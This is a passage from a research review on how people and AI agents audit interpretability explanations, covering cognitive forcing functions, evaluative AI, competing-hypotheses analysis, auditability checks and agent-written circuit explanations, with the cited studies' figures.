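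Practice may explain part of the change, because everyone used the attributions first and the slider second. The faults were also easy to guess from the pictures. Every participant corrected every fault, so the study can't show whether steering helps with hard ones. One person corrected the banana fault on the fourth attempt without recognising the problem or finding the feature responsible, so a corrected output doesn't prove that the diagnosis was correct.

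Seven participants tested their ideas by suppressing a suspect feature, and only two by amplifying a feature that supported the right answer. Labarta and colleagues suggest that the interface encouraged this, because it ranked features by their contribution to the wrong prediction. The ranking also makes suppression a less independent test than it seems. Switching off a feature changes its activation by $-a_j$, so if the score responds roughly in a straight line,

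$$\Delta y \approx -a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} = -R_j$$

In that case, the attribution has already predicted the result. The test adds the most information when the response is nonlinear, for example because another feature takes over. The slider also can't test whether the model failed because a feature was inactive, since doubling zero gives zero. A control that sets the activation to a chosen value would allow that test.

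Only one participant understood the slider. Four thought it adjusted the model's weights, and one thought it fine-tuned the model. Someone who believes either might conclude that correcting one image had repaired the model. A short note beside the slider could prevent this mistake, but it wouldn't show whether the correction works on other images, which three participants raised as a concern.

The agents in the CHIVE test did not benefit from inspection tools, but they could not steer the model, so the result is not evidence against this remedy.

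### Making people think before they accept an answer

A cognitive forcing function interrupts a quick judgement so that the person has to think. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this on 199 online workers, who looked at photos of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion at once, while others had to click to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first.

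| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong about a meal, forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices, but people still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Overall, forcing made almost no difference to the share of correct choices. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it, so forcing probably led them to reject some good suggestions as well as bad ones.

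Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more on the strictest measure, which required both spotting the right ingredient and choosing the best replacement. On the meals the AI got wrong, their score rose from 2% to 11%, while other people's rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be chance. Both groups improved at spotting the right ingredient.

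The content of the interruption may also matter. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained planted errors. One prompt asked people to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, and another asked what would happen if a step changed. People accepted fewer faulty drafts with the assumptions prompt than with the "what if" prompt, although they found the "what if" prompt more helpful. Neither differed significantly from no prompt.

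Even the advantage of the assumptions prompt is uncertain. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, this prompt had the worst accuracy, and the odds of correct feedback were less than half those with no prompt. The adjusted analysis also reverses which tasks were hard, so the outcome may be coded backwards.

Hiding a feature's label until the auditor has read the examples and written her own might reduce misreading, though this is an inference. It would take her a minute or so per feature. She might also stick to a bad first guess, as some of the experts in the Titanic study did, so an experimenter should count both the good labels that auditors reject and the bad ones they accept.

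### Showing evidence for and against each hypothesis

A user who is forced to pause must still accept or reject the AI's answer. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that this encourages users to fixate on that answer, because the usual explanation gives reasons for it and against all the others. Miller proposes that a tool should usually make no recommendation and instead present the evidence for and against each hypothesis the user chooses to consider. Miller recommends this for decisions important and infrequent enough to justify the time, which describes many audits.

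Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a tool using weight of evidence, which compares how likely an observation is if a hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false:

$$\text{woe}(h : e) = \log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

The auditor who named a feature "legal text" could have used this score if someone had thought of an alternative label, such as "formal prose". Suppose that is the only alternative, and that under either label the feature has a 90% chance of firing on a lease. If it fires, the weight of evidence for "legal text" is log(0.9/0.9), or zero, so the lease does not support her label. A scientific abstract would have a 90% chance of activating a formal-prose feature but perhaps a 5% chance of activating a legal one. If the feature fires on the abstract, the weight of evidence is log(0.05/0.9), or about −2.9,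 which counts against her label.

In the experiments by Le and colleagues, people made more accurate decisions when they saw evidence for and against each option than when they saw either recommendations or explanations alone. They also relied less on the AI, though they rejected good advice slightly more often than people who got recommendations. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the same approach to images and demonstrates it with evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

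Two later tests were less encouraging. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 lay people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four workers earned more than the median. One group could click to see evidence for and against. Its average error was 0.23, compared with 0.20 for people with no help and 0.25 for always answering 50%. The differences between groups could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. People who could see the evidence also took about ten seconds longer per worker than people without help.

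Only 57 of the 91 people in that group opened the evidence in every round. The evidence also came from a model that was only slightly more accurate than unaided people, so even a careful reader had little to gain from it. In the earlier experiments, Le and colleagues showed some of the evidence without requiring a click, which may partly explain their better result.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked at which mistakes people made as well as how many. They showed 290 lay people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time. Their analysis separates how well people can tell the two cases apart, $d'$, from how much evidence they need before saying yes, $c$:

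$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

$H$ is the share of real themes a person accepts, $F$ is the share of false themes they accept, and $Z$ converts each share to a position on the normal curve. Suppose one person accepts 70% of real themes and 10% of false ones, and another accepts 90% and 30%. If half the themes are real, both are right 80% of the time, and both have a $d'$ of about 1.8. But $c$ is about 0.38 for the first person and −0.38 for the second, who needs less evidence to accept a theme.

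Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who got recommendations had lower thresholds than people without AI. People who got evidence without a recommendation had about the same threshold as people without AI. They also took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who got only a recommendation.

Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias, but the estimated baseline for $c$ was 1.16, which is very cautious, and the recommendations lowered it by only 0.19 to 0.34. Whether this shift is harmful depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. An auditor trying not to miss a dangerous feature might want a lower threshold, but one about to publish an accusation would not.

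### Competing hypotheses among intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies teach a stricter way to compare explanations, called the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists the possible explanations along one side of a table and the evidence along the other, then marks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. This should help reduce confirmation bias, because the analyst has to check every piece of evidence against the rival explanations too.

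Analysis of competing hypotheses became popular before anyone had tested it properly. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reported that there was little evidence of how analysts apply such techniques or whether they work. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts recently trained in the method with untrained colleagues from the same cohort. The trained analysts' probabilities were less consistent with one another and slightly less accurate. Whitesmith (2019) found that the method did not reduce confirmation bias in a realistic scenario.

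Real analysts must also judge whether a source is reliable. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) point out that participants in earlier evaluations could assume the numerical evidence was perfectly accurate, so their study tested the method on uncertain evidence from sources of varying reliability. The group using the method gave probabilities that were no more consistent than those from a group using no technique.

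The table itself may be part of the problem. Counting the evidence against each explanation ignores how likely the explanation was to begin with and any evidence in its favour. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* adds that going through the evidence item by item discourages analysts from noticing when items depend on one another. Auditors would often face this problem. For example, ten top-activating examples from the same website would look like ten independent observations if each had its own row.

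Writing down a rival explanation probably helps an auditor, since people testing a theory often have only one in mind. The case for then adding up marks in a table is much weaker.

### Predictions, negative cases and random baselines

Other habits limit how freely a researcher can interpret a result after seeing it. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. The paper proposes that the field agree on minimum checks, such as these:

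| Pitfall | Check |
|---|---|
| The explanation fits only the data examined | Test it on altered inputs and on data held back from the analysis |
| The researcher shows only cases that worked | Use random or complete samples, and report the negative cases |
| The method might find patterns in anything | Run it on a random baseline and confirm that the results get worse |
| The evidence is only an association | Change the component and measure the effect |

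Any one of the three meanings found for the BERT neuron would have failed the check on new data. A baseline matters because many features from random networks also look interpretable.

Researchers can also go wrong by choosing how to measure an effect after seeing the results. In activation patching, a researcher copies one component's activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures how much the output changes. Lan and colleagues note that switching the measure from probabilities to the raw scores used to compute them can change which components look most important. The choice of prompts also affects the results. Trying several measures and sets of prompts carries the same risk as browsing many features. If an irrelevant component has a 5% chance of looking important in any one analysis, it has about a 46% chance of looking important at least once in 12 independent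 analyses, which is how many a researcher runs by trying three measures on four sets of prompts.

Real analyses overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a reader who sees only the successful analysis can't adjust for it. A prediction written beforehand solves this if it names the measure, the prompts, and the direction and rough size of the expected effect. Lindsey and colleagues did part of this when they settled their labels before steering.

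Writing a prediction takes minutes, but a random baseline can require training another SAE on a randomised copy of the model. The main drawback of reporting negative cases is that the researcher's story becomes less tidy. Lan and colleagues point out that researchers get little career reward for checking small parts of other people's papers. They propose a public platform where people could post replications, failed experiments and partial results and get credit for them. Each claim would list the claims it depends on, and people following it would get a warning if one of those turned out to be false.

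Some researchers may object that formal standards would restrict a young field, so Lan and colleagues say the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision. They also say that meeting the guidelines should be only one consideration in judging a study, because a study that passes a checklist can look more rigorous than it is. They have not yet recruited users for the platform or tested it.

No experiment has compared auditors who follow these habits with auditors who don't. The support for them comes from statistical reasoning and from mistakes that such checks have already exposed, which is enough to justify the ones that take little effort.

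### Agents that test their own explanations

AI agents could do much of this testing, which people often skip because it is slow. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, measured how well agents do it. They used 84 circuits, which are the parts of a model that together carry out a task. The circuits came from small models based on known programs, so the researchers could look up the true role of each of the 163 components. An agent examined a component, proposed what it did, planned an experiment and wrote the code to run it. If the result contradicted its hypothesis, the agent could propose another, up to three in total.

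The three strongest models, all available by spring 2026, formed hypotheses that nearly always followed from what they had observed. People rated the fit at 1.94 out of 2 on a sample of 17 components. The agents more often went wrong at the next stage:

| Model | Does the plan test the hypothesis? (0 to 2) | Code that ran without error | Circuits whose task it described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
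| GPT-5.4 | 1.71 | 52% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.24 | 93% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.41 | 80% | 83% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.71 | 62% | 25% |

In one case, the component detected words typical of spam. An agent proposed that the component combined information from earlier words, and planned to test this by disabling part of it and checking whether performance fell. Performance could fall even if the component didn't use earlier words, so the experiment couldn't test the hypothesis. Wason's students made a similar mistake when they chose triples that fitted both their rule and his. Newer models will probably write better code, but that wouldn't fix a badly chosen experiment.

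Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribing any steps. It changed the model's activations in only 15 cases. It relied on observation in 12 others, and in the remaining four it inferred the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the model. Yet it described the task correctly 77% of the time, as often as the structured agent did, so a correct description is poor evidence that an agent tested anything.

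An agent's score on small circuits may also be a poor guide to how well it explains larger models. When the researchers tested the agents on a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers in the open model Llama-3-8B, Claude explained eight components correctly and GPT-5.4 six. Gemini, which had described the most tasks correctly on the benchmark, explained one correctly and got seven wrong. It often mistook signals that merely accompanied the answer for causes. One circuit is not enough to show which model is better.

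Agents can also be made to consider rival hypotheses. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that keeps several hypotheses about an SAE feature and tests each on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that shouldn't. One feature's original label was about expressing knowledge of technology, but the agent found that the feature responded to informal French in discussions of technology.

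A revised label ranked above the original for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model behind the agent. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the agent could produce four revisions. If all five labels were equally good and the ranking were random, a revision would come first 80% of the time. A fairer comparison would choose one revision in advance and test it against the original on new texts. The agent's record of failed hypotheses may be more useful to an auditor than the ranking, because she can use it to skip alternatives that have already failed. When several explanations fit about equally well, the agent reports them all.

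### Reviewing what the agents write

Agents can produce explanations faster than people can check them. An AI practitioner interviewed for *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) said of current practice, "we do not inspect every example". The researchers built a tool to help people decide which explanations to read. It shows three automatic quality scores for each explanation and lets users filter by any combination of them.

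Sixteen people with machine learning experience, most of them PhD students, tried the tool and a spreadsheet-style alternative that showed the same information. They had ten minutes with each to find faulty explanations or questionable scores. The explanations were a model's reasons for its answers to questions about images, so the results may not apply to explanations of circuits.

Participants flagged an average of 2.44 examples with ExCritique and 1.69 with the spreadsheet. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.04 to 1.47, so the gain could be very small. Participants opened about six examples with each tool. Hossain and colleagues did not check whether the flagged examples were real problems, so some of the extra flags may have been false alarms. Participants felt they understood the explanations' quality better with ExCritique but rated it no easier to use than the spreadsheet.

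The automatic scores can mislead reviewers too. In one example, a model said that a cow and a sheep had a symbiotic relationship, when the correct answer was that they were competing. The explanation got a perfect score for mentioning the important things in the picture, because it mentioned both animals. The other two scores were low, so a reviewer could have noticed the problem by comparing all three instead of trusting only the first.

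Reviewers of circuit explanations need to see the experiments as well as the scores. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible, so reviewers can distinguish an explanation that passed a test from one whose test never ran. Reviewers could start with the explanations that have no successful test, but they should also read a random sample of those that appear sound. If 5% of these are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. Reading 60 would take just over 90 minutes at the pace of the ExCritique participants, and a reviewer could still fail to recognise the mistake.
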